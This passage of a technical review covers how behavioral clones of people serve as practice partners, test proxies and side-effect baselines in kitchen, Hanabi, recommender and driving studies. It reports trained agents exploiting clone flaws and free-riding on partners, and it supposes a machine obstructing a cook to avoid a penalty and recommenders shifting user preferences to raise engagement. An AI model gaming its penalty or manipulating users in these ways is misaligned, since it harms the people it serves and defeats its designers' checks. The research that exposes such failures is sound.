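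Zhang and colleagues' own method, CECP, also varies the partners. It first trains several self-play agents in randomly generated kitchens and saves early, middle and late versions of each to provide partners of different skill. The final agent then practises with all of these partners in random kitchens and learns to predict the kitchen's next state, which requires some ability to anticipate the partner's actions.

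Kang and colleagues create variety in a single environment by penalizing practice partners for entering randomly chosen states, so they have to find other ways to do the task. In one test, four agents start in the middle of a grid and score most if each goes to a different goal. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves but only 77 with agents from separate training runs, which had divided the goals differently. Agents trained with the new method scored 957 with separately trained partners.

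Zhang and colleagues trained CECP and five other agents without human data, and CECP scored significantly higher than the others in a study with 73 people. So human data isn't necessary for making a good kitchen partner. But the study didn't include a clone-trained agent, so it doesn't show whether adding human data would help. An agent that cooperates well with almost anyone may also be useless for predicting what a particular person will do next.

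### Agents that exploit their practice partner

An agent in training cannot distinguish a human habit from an error in the clone, and it will use either if that raises its score. The simplest case in the kitchen study was free-riding. When Carroll and colleagues trained agents with a competent clone from the start, the agents often let the clone do all the cooking and never learned to cook well themselves. The researchers therefore started most of the clone-trained agents with self-play. Even then, in one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, the trained agent left most of the hard work to its partner.

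A planner can fail even when its human model is only slightly wrong. Carroll and colleagues' planner failed when it was paired with the test clone but used the practice clone to predict its partner's actions. Both clones always took their top-ranked action, so the planner and the test clone often stayed in a loop until the end of the run and scored little or nothing. The researchers tested this in only two kitchens, for 100 timesteps at a time.

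Suppose the planner predicts that its partner will leave a narrow passage at the next step, so it waits. If the partner stays, the situation hasn't changed, so the planner makes the same prediction and waits again. The two clones might differ in only one state out of hundreds and have almost the same log loss, but that difference is enough to ruin the game.

Reinforcement learning can also exploit errors in a clone that cause less obvious problems. In Hu and colleagues' Hanabi study, an agent trained with a clone scored 23.19 points out of 25 when playing with that clone, while two copies of the clone averaged 19.72. They suspected that the agent had overfitted, or learned to suit this particular partner. For instance, it might have found an unusual hint that made the clone choose a better card. A person given the same hint might be confused, or decide that the partner made no sense and stop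 trying.

The agent scored much lower with people, and its scores depended on who they were. The table shows the average scores of Hu and colleagues' 56 testers by skill, along with their scores when paired with a human expert. The new agent is the one trained with a penalty for moves people rarely make.

| Testers | With a human expert | With the clone-trained agent | With the new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
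| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 2 newcomers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Overfitting can't explain the whole drop from 23.19 to 16.73, because many of the testers were weaker and less consistent than the clone. The experts' scores are more informative. Experts scored 23.14 with other experts, so lack of skill doesn't explain their 16.93 with the clone-trained agent. However, the clone was trained on games from BoardGameArena, and most experts play elsewhere and use different conventions. They may have had trouble with the agent because it had learned other players' habits, rather than because it had exploited a flaw in the clone.

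The experts who played repeatedly with the clone-trained agent scored higher, at 21.21 points. They may have learned its habits, but differences between the two groups could also explain the gap.

### Rare situations that average scores miss

If an agent fails only when its partner leaves the keyboard, the failure may barely change its average score, and a small study with people may miss it. If one person in 100 leaves during a game, a study with 20 people has an 82% chance of including nobody who does. Among 10,000 users of a product, about 100 would leave.

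In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott and colleagues borrowed a solution from software engineering. Programmers write unit tests, which check whether a program gives the right result in a specific case. For the kitchen, the researchers wrote tests with a clear correct response, such as these:

- A finished soup is standing on a counter. The agent should deliver it.
- The partner is trying to deliver a soup, and the agent is in the way. The agent should move.
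- The partner has stopped moving. The agent should notice this and take over the partner's work.

They set up each situation in several slightly different arrangements and ran 50 trials of each test. To check that the tests were fair, they ran a hand-written planner on them. It passed 86% of the tests on unusual kitchen states, 95% of those on unusual partners, and 75% of those that required remembering what the partner had done. No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65% overall.

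The researchers also measured each agent's average score with 20 test partners, half of them clones and half hand-written models of people. One method, starting each practice game from a situation in a recording of two people, raised the agents' scores on the unit tests. However, their average scores stayed the same if they practised with clones and fell if they practised with the hand-written models, so someone who looked only at average scores would have rejected the method.

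A second comparison showed that the choice of test partners can favor an agent. Agents that practised with a mixture of clones and hand-written models had clearly higher average scores than those that practised with clones alone, but did about equally well on the unit tests. Knott and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the test partners were also a mixture of clones and hand-written models. The clones used for practice and testing came from different games, but this didn't remove the advantage of practising with similar partners.

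A later study, *PopGen* (2026), tested agents with scripted partners that did only part of the work. When the partner served soups but never fetched onions, a self-play agent put no onions in the pot over 50 games, so the pair made no soup. The study's own agent put in about five per game. With a partner that filled the pot but didn't start it, the self-play agent fetched a dish about 22 times per game and never started cooking. The study's own agent also did poorly with this partner, serving less than one soup per game.

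Tests with scripted partners reveal failures that wouldn't appear with a competent clone, because the clone does its own share of the work. They don't show how often people behave like the scripted partners, so they can't replace a model of human behavior. A designer needs to know both how likely a person is to stop cooking and how the agent responds if that happens.

### The AH2AC2 benchmark

Dizdarević and colleagues created the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2) so that Hanabi researchers could test their agents with the same human-like partners. It provides four proxies, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. The team began with clones that remember the course of the game, fitted to nearly all of the games in their collection. These clones were brittle when they played with copies of themselves. The two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of their games,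 and the three-player clones in 76% and 66%.

Each clone then trained by playing with copies of itself for five billion timesteps, with a penalty, similar to the one in piKL, for departing from its original action probabilities. None of the resulting proxies scored zero in more than 0.34% of its games. The two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points when playing with copies of themselves, close to the human average of 23.09.

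Dizdarević and colleagues also keep the proxies private. To test an agent, a team registers and receives a single online evaluation of 1,000 games per setting. This separates training from testing more strictly than the kitchen study did, since nobody outside the project can train an agent with the test partners.

Dizdarević and colleagues checked in four ways whether the proxies were still human-like. First, they paired each proxy with its original clone, and these pairs generally scored much better than two copies of the clone. Second, they measured how well the proxies predicted human actions in games kept out of training. The two-player proxies each matched 63% of actions, 3 and 8 percentage points fewer than their original clones, and their log loss was 0.05 and 0.07 higher.

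The third check compared people and the proxies on two averages. The first was how much players knew about the cards they played, on a scale from 0 to 1. People scored 0.44 in two-player games, and the proxies scored 0.43 and 0.44. The second was how often players gave a hint when they could, which was 47% for people and 45% and 48% for the proxies. Finally, the researchers went through one game move by move and judged that the proxy had followed the human conventions in 88% of its moves.

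These checks are good evidence that the extra practice didn't replace the human conventions with entirely new ones, which could easily have happened. When Dizdarević and colleagues removed the penalty in a separate experiment, the resulting agent never scored zero in 5,000 games with itself, but it matched only 33% of human actions, compared with 67% for the clone it started from.

The checks give weaker evidence that the proxies are faithful in detail. Playing well with the original clone shows that a proxy kept the clone's conventions, including any the clone had learned incorrectly. Average measures of play can also hide large differences. Two players who play unhinted cards equally often get the same score for how much they knew about their cards, even if one plays them exactly when a subtle convention calls for it and the other plays them at the wrong times. Fukushima and Puphal, whose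 small clones lost such rare conventions, warn that a proxy can match people on common conventions and still differ from them where people differ from machines, though they didn't test the AH2AC2 proxies.

The move-by-move check covered only one game, with no human game for comparison. In that game, one player should have played a blue 3 but didn't for three of its turns in a row. Dizdarević and colleagues describe the proxies' mistakes as human-like, but we would need to measure how often people make this mistake to know whether it is.

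It is also unclear how the proxies respond to partners unlike any in the recordings, although the benchmark depends on these responses. Dizdarević and colleagues expect a proxy to recognize from earlier moves that its partner uses different conventions and to take this into account. But the recorded players all used the H-Group conventions, and each proxy later practiced only with itself. None of the four checks involved an unfamiliar machine partner. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate validation must come from people playing with the proxies, which they leave to future work.

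### Do proxies and people rank agents in the same order?

A proxy with many faults can still be useful for comparing agents if it ranks them in the same order as people would. The table shows two-player results from the first AH2AC2 leaderboard. The last column treats each agent's own policy as a prediction of what people do.

| Agent | Score with the proxies | Log loss on human actions |
|---|---|---|
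| OBL, no human data | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Agent trained with a clone of the released games | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious co-play, no human data | 14.01 | 3.52 |
| Clone of the released games, improved by penalized self-play | 12.76 | 0.96 |
| Self-play, no human data | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Clone of the released games | 2.12 | 0.86 |
| *For comparison, with access to the full collection:* | | |
| The proxies themselves | 22.76 | 0.54 |
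| Agent trained with a clone of the full collection | 22.59 | 5.00 |

Off-belief learning (OBL) belongs to the same series as the level-5 agent in Fukushima and Puphal's tests. Fictitious co-play trains an agent to play with many self-play agents saved at different stages of their training. Among the agents limited to the released games, the clone predicted people best and scored worst. A high place on this leaderboard therefore doesn't show that an agent can be used to answer questions about human behavior.

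OBL's lead might not hold with people. If the proxies have lost some rare human conventions, an agent that never learned those conventions would find the proxies easier to play with than people. The leaderboard would then favor agents trained without human data. However, nobody has shown that the proxies have lost these conventions.

The gap between agents also depends on the people the proxy imitates. Hu and colleagues report that OBL and a related method scored around 16 points with a clone similar to theirs, while agents trained with human data scored around 23. On the AH2AC2 leaderboard, the gap between OBL and the agent trained with a clone of the full collection is only about 1.5 points. The two comparisons used different clones, and extra practice made the AH2AC2 proxies more robust partners. The agent trained on the full collection also had an unfair advantage, because its practice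 clone and the test proxies were built from the same games.

Which agent works best may also depend on the player's skill. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, beginners and intermediate players scored slightly higher with the clone-trained agent, while experts scored higher with the new one. The groups were small, so these differences could be due to chance. If they are real, no single proxy can rank the agents correctly for everyone.

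The kitchen studies offer some evidence that results with clones agree with results with people. In 2019, the clone-trained agent performed best with the test clone and, by a smaller margin, with people. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues' method performed best with cloned proxies across all five original layouts, and with people in the two layouts tested with them, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Kang and colleagues also report that their method works well with real people.

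Agreement on the best agent is weak evidence that the proxies rank agents as humans do. Two unrelated rankings of six agents would have the same agent in first place about one time in six. It would be more informative to know whether the proxies also rank the other agents correctly, especially those with similar scores, since researchers often have to choose between two versions of the same agent.

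Zhang and colleagues also kept each human game to 200 timesteps, half the length of the 2019 games, and each person played with six different agents. People had little time to adapt to any one agent, so the test was closer to conditions where a fixed clone is a fair substitute for a person. With longer use, the agents' ranking could change. Suppose one agent serves 8 soups with a clone and another serves 6 because it always takes an unexpected route. If people learn the route after a few games, they might serve 9 with the second agent and still 8 with the first.

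The score is sometimes a poor measure of cooperation. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* attributes the flat scores of human-AI pairs in its kitchen experiment to an AI partner that could do most of the work alone. Pairs of people improved as they worked out shared strategies. An agent that strong could get similar scores with a good clone, a poor clone or a person.

People may also rank agents by something other than the score, which is all that a test with a clone provides. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people play Hanabi with AI partners and then asked which partners they preferred. The final score predicted these preferences less well than measures calculated without any human players, including how varied the agent's actions were and how well it worked with other AI agents. The two rankings can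 agree, though. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the highest-scoring agent also got the best ratings for adapting to its partner and for not being frustrating.

Researchers could validate a set of proxies by having a dozen agents of varying quality play with the proxies and with people in the same kitchens, then reporting how closely the two rankings of the agents match. They would need to repeat the comparison as new agents appear, even if the proxies ranked earlier agents correctly. Once developers choose their methods by how well they do with a particular set of proxies, the leading agents will increasingly be those that suit the proxies' errors.

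## A clone inside a side-effect penalty

If a clone serves as a test partner, its errors distort a score, but if it supplies the baseline of a side-effect penalty, they change what the machine learns to do. Suppose a machine cleans the kitchen floor while a person cooks, and its designer doesn't want the cleaning to reduce the number of soups the cook delivers. The designer needs to know how many soups the cook would have delivered if the machine had stood idle.

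### From rollouts to a penalty

With the inaction baseline, the procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the baseline, here a game in which the machine stands idle from the first timestep.
2. Put the clone in the cook's place in a simulator of the kitchen.
3. Run many rollouts with the machine idle and note the outcome of each, such as the number of soups.
4. Collect the same outcomes with the machine cleaning. They can come from games with real cooks or, for a plan that nobody has tried, from more rollouts with the clone.
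5. Measure the distance between the two sets of outcomes.
6. Multiply the distance by the weight $\beta$ and subtract the result from the machine's reward.

A single rollout with the machine idle wouldn't be enough, because it would differ from the real game for many reasons unrelated to the machine. Lindner and colleagues point out that in chaotic environments, comparing one course of events with another penalizes almost everything an agent does. They recommend comparing probabilities instead, and in 2021 they knew of no penalty that did so.

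*SafeLife 1.0* compares distributions in this way, but only to score agents after training. Its program runs a copy of the starting board without the agent for as long as the agent's run lasted, then collects the next 1,000 states. It also collects the 1,000 states that follow the agent's run. For each location and cell type, it then calculates the share of states in which the location holds that type.

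The distance between the two sets of shares is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one into the other. Moving a cell by one square counts as about 0.2, and creating or removing one counts as 1. The calculation is simpler for a single number, such as the number of soups delivered. If the cook always delivers 5 soups beside an idle machine, but beside a working one delivers 0 in half the games and 10 in the other half, the averages are equal but the distance is 5.

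SafeLife's measure treats each location separately, so it can miss changes in which events happen at the same time. Suppose a clean dish is on the counter half the time and the soup is ready half the time, whether the machine is idle or cleaning. When the machine is idle, a dish is always there when the soup is ready, but when the machine is cleaning, one never is. The measured distance is zero, but the cook now has to wait for a dish every time.

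Comparing distributions also doesn't show which people the machine affected. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes two treatments that both leave 80% of patients alive. One never harms anyone, while the other kills some patients who would have lived untreated, and they make up 10% of all patients. Telling the treatments apart requires individual-level counterfactuals, which recordings don't determine.

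Chance produces some apparent side effects. Two SafeLife distributions without the agent still differ by roughly 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. This noise shrinks with the square root of the number of states, so reducing it to 1% would take about 100,000 states. More rollouts also reduce the noise in the kitchen, but they don't correct errors in the clone. SafeLife has no such errors because it simulates the board using the exact rules, and version 1.0 contains no people or other agents.

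SafeLife also takes all 1,000 states from one long run, which works because its patterns settle or regrow quickly. One long run with a clone would sample only one simulated cook's behavior, so the kitchen states need to come from separate rollouts.

### How a stuck clone hides a loss

Suppose the cook delivers 5 soups on average when the machine is idle and 3 when it cleans along the shortest route, because it keeps getting in her way. The true loss is 2 soups. In the idle rollouts, however, the clone often gets stuck at a counter and delivers only 2 soups. The program compares the 3 soups from real games with this baseline and records a gain of 1.

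The machine's penalty depends on how gains are treated. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish a truncated difference, which penalizes only losses, from an absolute difference, which penalizes any change. With a truncated difference, the machine receives no penalty for the 2 soups it kept the cook from delivering. With an absolute difference, it is penalized for 1 soup, and it could avoid that penalty by obstructing her until she delivers only the 2 soups the clone predicts.

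The opposite error occurs if the clone is too skilled, perhaps because search has improved it. If it predicts 8 soups, the program records a loss of 5 instead of 2. The program would also penalize an idle machine for 3 soups that no real cook would have delivered.

The table shows how these errors change the machine's choice when the difference is truncated and the penalty is one point per soup. The machine earns an extra point for taking the short route and gives up a point if it stops cleaning to fetch onions for the cook.

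| What the machine does | Cleaning points | Soups delivered | Total, true baseline of 5 | Total, clone predicts 2 | Total, clone predicts 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the short route | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | −4 |
| Keeps clear of the cook | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Fetches onions | −1 | 8 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With the true baseline, the machine does best by staying out of the cook's way. With the stuck clone it takes the short route, and with the skilled clone it interferes in the cooking to raise the cook's output to 8 soups. A designer therefore can't make the penalty safe by deliberately underestimating or overestimating the cook.

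The baseline matters here because the penalty treats losses and gains differently. If the penalty counted gains as negative losses, a wrong baseline would raise or lower all three totals by the same amount and leave the machine's choice unchanged. But the machine would then fetch onions even with the true baseline, because the penalty would reward it for soups.

When the clone plays the cook in both sets of rollouts, some of its errors cancel. A clone that delivers 3 soups too few in each would predict 2 soups with the machine idle and 0 with it cleaning, which gives the correct loss of 2. A clone that ignores the machine would predict 2 in both cases and record no loss. Predicting the difference the machine makes therefore matters more for scoring a plan than predicting the totals.

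### What each baseline asks of the clone

The initial-state baseline needs no clone, but the others need predictions about people in quite different circumstances.

| What the clone simulates | Where the rollout starts | How far it runs | Recordings that could cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inaction baseline | The start of the game | The whole game so far | People without the machine, or beside an idle one |
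| Stepwise baseline | The present situation | Until delayed effects appear | Games in which the machine stopped partway |
| A planned action | The present situation | Until delayed effects appear | Games in which the machine took that action |

The full inaction baseline requires the longest rollouts, and a clone's errors can grow over them. But records from before the machine arrived may cover what people do without it. The designer can also compute this baseline just once for each starting situation, because it doesn't depend on what the machine plans to do.

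Stepwise rollouts can be much shorter. Krakovna and colleagues give the state $k$ steps ahead a weight of $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first 20 steps carry 88% of the weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, they carry 18%, and the clone must stay accurate for about 200 steps to cover most of the rest. A low $\gamma$ makes the clone's task easier but gives little weight to slow effects, such as a cook gradually giving up on the soup.

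These rollouts start from situations that the machine helped create. After 200 timesteps of cleaning, the cook may be working at an unusual counter with a row of onions beside her, and the old records may contain nothing similar. The rollouts are also run again at every step, so with 1,000 for each of six possible actions, a 400-step game requires 2.4 million.

In the usual version of the stepwise penalty, the machine takes its planned action and then does nothing for the rest of the rollout. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent which jumps can't plan its landing. If the cleaning machine enters a narrow passage, it stays there for the rest of the rollout, so the penalty penalizes it for a long blockage even though it would have moved on at the next step. The clone also has to predict how a cook reacts to a machine that stops in front of her.

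Lindner and colleagues suggest letting the machine follow its current policy in the rollout instead. This removes the imaginary blockage, but the clone then also has to predict reactions to everything the machine goes on to do. The predictions also need updating whenever training changes the machine's policy.

### The 2022 recommender study

A recommender system chooses which items a website shows its users. If engineers train it to maximize long-term engagement, it may do better by changing people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, used a learned model of users to predict such changes before deployment and to penalize them. (Carroll also led the 2019 kitchen study.)

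The user model resembles a clone with memory. A neural network takes the lists a user has seen and the items she chose as input, and outputs a probability distribution over her current preferences. A fixed formula, the choice model, converts this distribution into a probability for each item on the next list. Training compares these probabilities with the item she actually chose, so it doesn't require data on her preferences.

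The program tests a new recommender by having it produce a list, drawing a choice from the user model, adding the list and the choice to the history, and repeating. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) contrasts this approach with ready-made models of preference change, such as those from psychology.

For the baseline, Carroll and colleagues would ideally have known how preferences develop in people who can see all the content and choose freely. No such data exist, so they used a recommender that shows a random selection. They describe the resulting changes as natural preference shifts. The distance from this baseline is

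$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\big],$$

where $x_t$ describes the item the user chose and $u_t$ her preferences at that point. The vector $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ describes the preferences she would have had by then with random lists. Each product measures how much an item appeals to someone with those preferences, so $D$ is large if the recommender has taught her to like things she otherwise wouldn't. A second penalty replaces $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ with her initial preferences.

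All the users in the experiment were simulated, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. Their preferences were represented as directions on a circle, and most started near 130 degrees. Users with preferences near 80 or 270 degrees chose more consistently, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. When users saw random lists, their preferences drifted mostly toward one of these areas, while a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove them to the other.

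The researchers fitted the user model to 7,500 histories of ten choices each. They then trained some recommenders directly on the simulated users and others entirely inside the learned model. The combined score is the sum of engagement, how well the chosen items suited the user's initial preferences, and how well they suited her natural preferences.

| Long-term recommender | Engagement | Combined score | Combined score, as the model estimated it |
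|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on the users | 7.49 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalty, trained on the users | 5.28 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| No penalty, trained in the model | 6.40 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalty, trained in the model | 5.48 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalty reduced engagement somewhat but greatly raised the combined score. It worked almost as well when training took place inside the learned model. This is the study's most encouraging result for a designer who can't experiment on real users.

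The same data show how errors in the user model become errors in the penalty. For each recommender, $D$ is the engagement minus the appeal of the chosen items under natural preferences.

| Long-term recommender | True $D$ | $D$ according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on the users | 8.58 | 3.53 |
| Penalty, trained on the users | 0.71 | 1.54 |
| No penalty, trained in the model | 8.23 | 5.01 |
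| Penalty, trained in the model | 1.05 | 1.37 |

The model's estimate of the shift caused by the unpenalized recommender that learned from the users was less than half the true value. Its estimate for the penalized counterpart was about twice the true value. Carroll and colleagues emphasize that the estimates preserve the order of the policies. This holds between recommenders with and without a penalty, because the differences there are large enough to show despite big errors.

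However, the model wrongly ranked the penalized recommender trained inside it above the other penalized one, which did slightly better with the users. We would expect this if training exploited some of the model's errors, although the gap is small.

Carroll and colleagues also checked the baseline by comparing the model's predictions for 1,000 users with what happened when simulated users received random lists. The predicted drift in preferences resembled the drift in the simulation. This was a fairly mild test, because half of the training histories came from a recommender that showed the same random selection 80% of the time. The model was somewhat less accurate at predicting how particular users would have changed with random lists.

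The researchers designed the environment to reward manipulation, and they gave the method the correct choice model. The method still worked well with a moderately wrong choice model. That model also predicted choices less accurately, so engineers might notice the mistake in real data. Unlike the simulated users, real users can leave the website, and their preferences are more complicated.

### Courteous cars

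Two studies of self-driving cars penalize effects on a human driver directly. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) add a courtesy term to the car's costs:

$$\max\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\}.$$

Here $C_H$ is the driver's cost given the car's plan, which includes hard braking and lost speed. $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is her lowest possible cost in some alternative world. In simulation, a larger weight on this term made the car leave more room when it merged.

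The choice of alternative world can determine who goes first. In one scene, a human driver wants to turn right as the courteous car approaches from the left. If the alternative is a road without the car, she could have turned immediately, so the car slows down for her. If the alternative is the car continuing at its present speed, she would have had to wait anyway, so the car drives on without incurring a penalty.

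In *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) instead use the KL divergence to compare the probabilities of the other driver's actions with and without the autonomous car. This measure would be very sensitive to a clone's errors about rare actions. Suppose drivers change lanes with probability 0.3 when the car is absent and 0.05 when it is present. Lane changes then contribute $0.3 \times \ln(0.3/0.05) = 0.54$ to the divergence. If a clone predicts 0.001 instead of 0.05, the contribution rises to 1.71, although the probability is off by less than 5 percentage points.

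Both studies predict the driver's reactions from assumed goals instead of using a clone. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) also examines side effects on another party, but that party is a simulated human competing with a robot for batteries. No published experiment appears to have used a clone of real people in an impact penalty and then measured the effect on people.

### Several clones and wide intervals

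One safeguard is to fit several clones and check whether they agree. If five clones predict baselines of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 soups, the designer knows she can't trust the penalty yet. Using the highest or lowest prediction wouldn't solve the problem, because errors in either direction can make the machine behave badly. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a signal that the designer should give feedback, and disagreement between clones could be treated the same way.

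Agreement is less informative, because five clones that receive only the current state may all get stuck at the same counter and predict about 2 soups. Models of different kinds are more likely to disagree where it matters, as the black-box and goal-based models did in the merging test by Swamy and colleagues.

A designer could also attach an interval to the penalty, but the easiest one to calculate is misleading. If the number of soups typically varies by 1.5 between rollouts, the clone's average over 1,000 rollouts has a margin of error of only 0.09. The stuck clone's interval would run from about 1.9 to 2.1, even though the true baseline is 5. A useful interval has to include differences between clones and between cooks, and the designer can't tell from recorded games how wide it should be for an action that no machine has tried.

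An interval wide enough to reflect the real uncertainty may rule out too many plans. Suppose a plan might reduce the cook's output by anywhere from 0 to 5 soups, and the designer forbids plans that could reduce it by more than 1. The machine may then stop cleaning altogether. This does little harm in a kitchen, but Lindner and colleagues note that for an agent driving on a highway, doing nothing probably means a crash.

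### Switching the machine off

The most direct check of a baseline is to leave the machine idle in some games and count the soups. The average penalty in those games should be zero, apart from sampling noise, because the machine has done nothing. The program would instead record a gain of 3 soups with the stuck clone and a loss of 3 with the skilled clone.

If each game has a different cook and the total has a standard deviation of 1.5 soups, about 18 idle games give an 80% chance of detecting an error of 1 soup in the average. Detecting an error of half a soup takes about 71 games. The designer should choose the idle games at random, because the baseline would look too low if the machine idled only on quiet days. She should also compare the whole distribution, not just the average.

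These games can partly replace the clone they test. If they all start the same way, their average is itself an estimate of the full inaction baseline. The clone is still useful when starting situations vary too much for the designer to test each one.

Researchers can check the stepwise baseline by stopping the machine at random moments partway through a game. Whatever the cook does next is a real inaction rollout from a situation the machine helped to create. To check predictions about how the cook reacts to a particular action, the machine would have to take that action at random moments and then stop, because the cook has no such action to react to in games where the machine is idle throughout.

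A short break also differs from a world without the machine, because habits carry over and people who expect it back tomorrow may leave the floor dirty. Records from before the machine arrived avoid this problem, but the people or the kitchen may have changed since.

On a website, engineers could show random lists to a small share of users and compare their choices with the model's predictions. This would test how well a baseline like the one in the recommender study predicts behavior, but not whether it captures preferences. Two different sets of preferences can produce the same choices, so a model could predict every click correctly and still give the wrong penalty for a shift in preferences.
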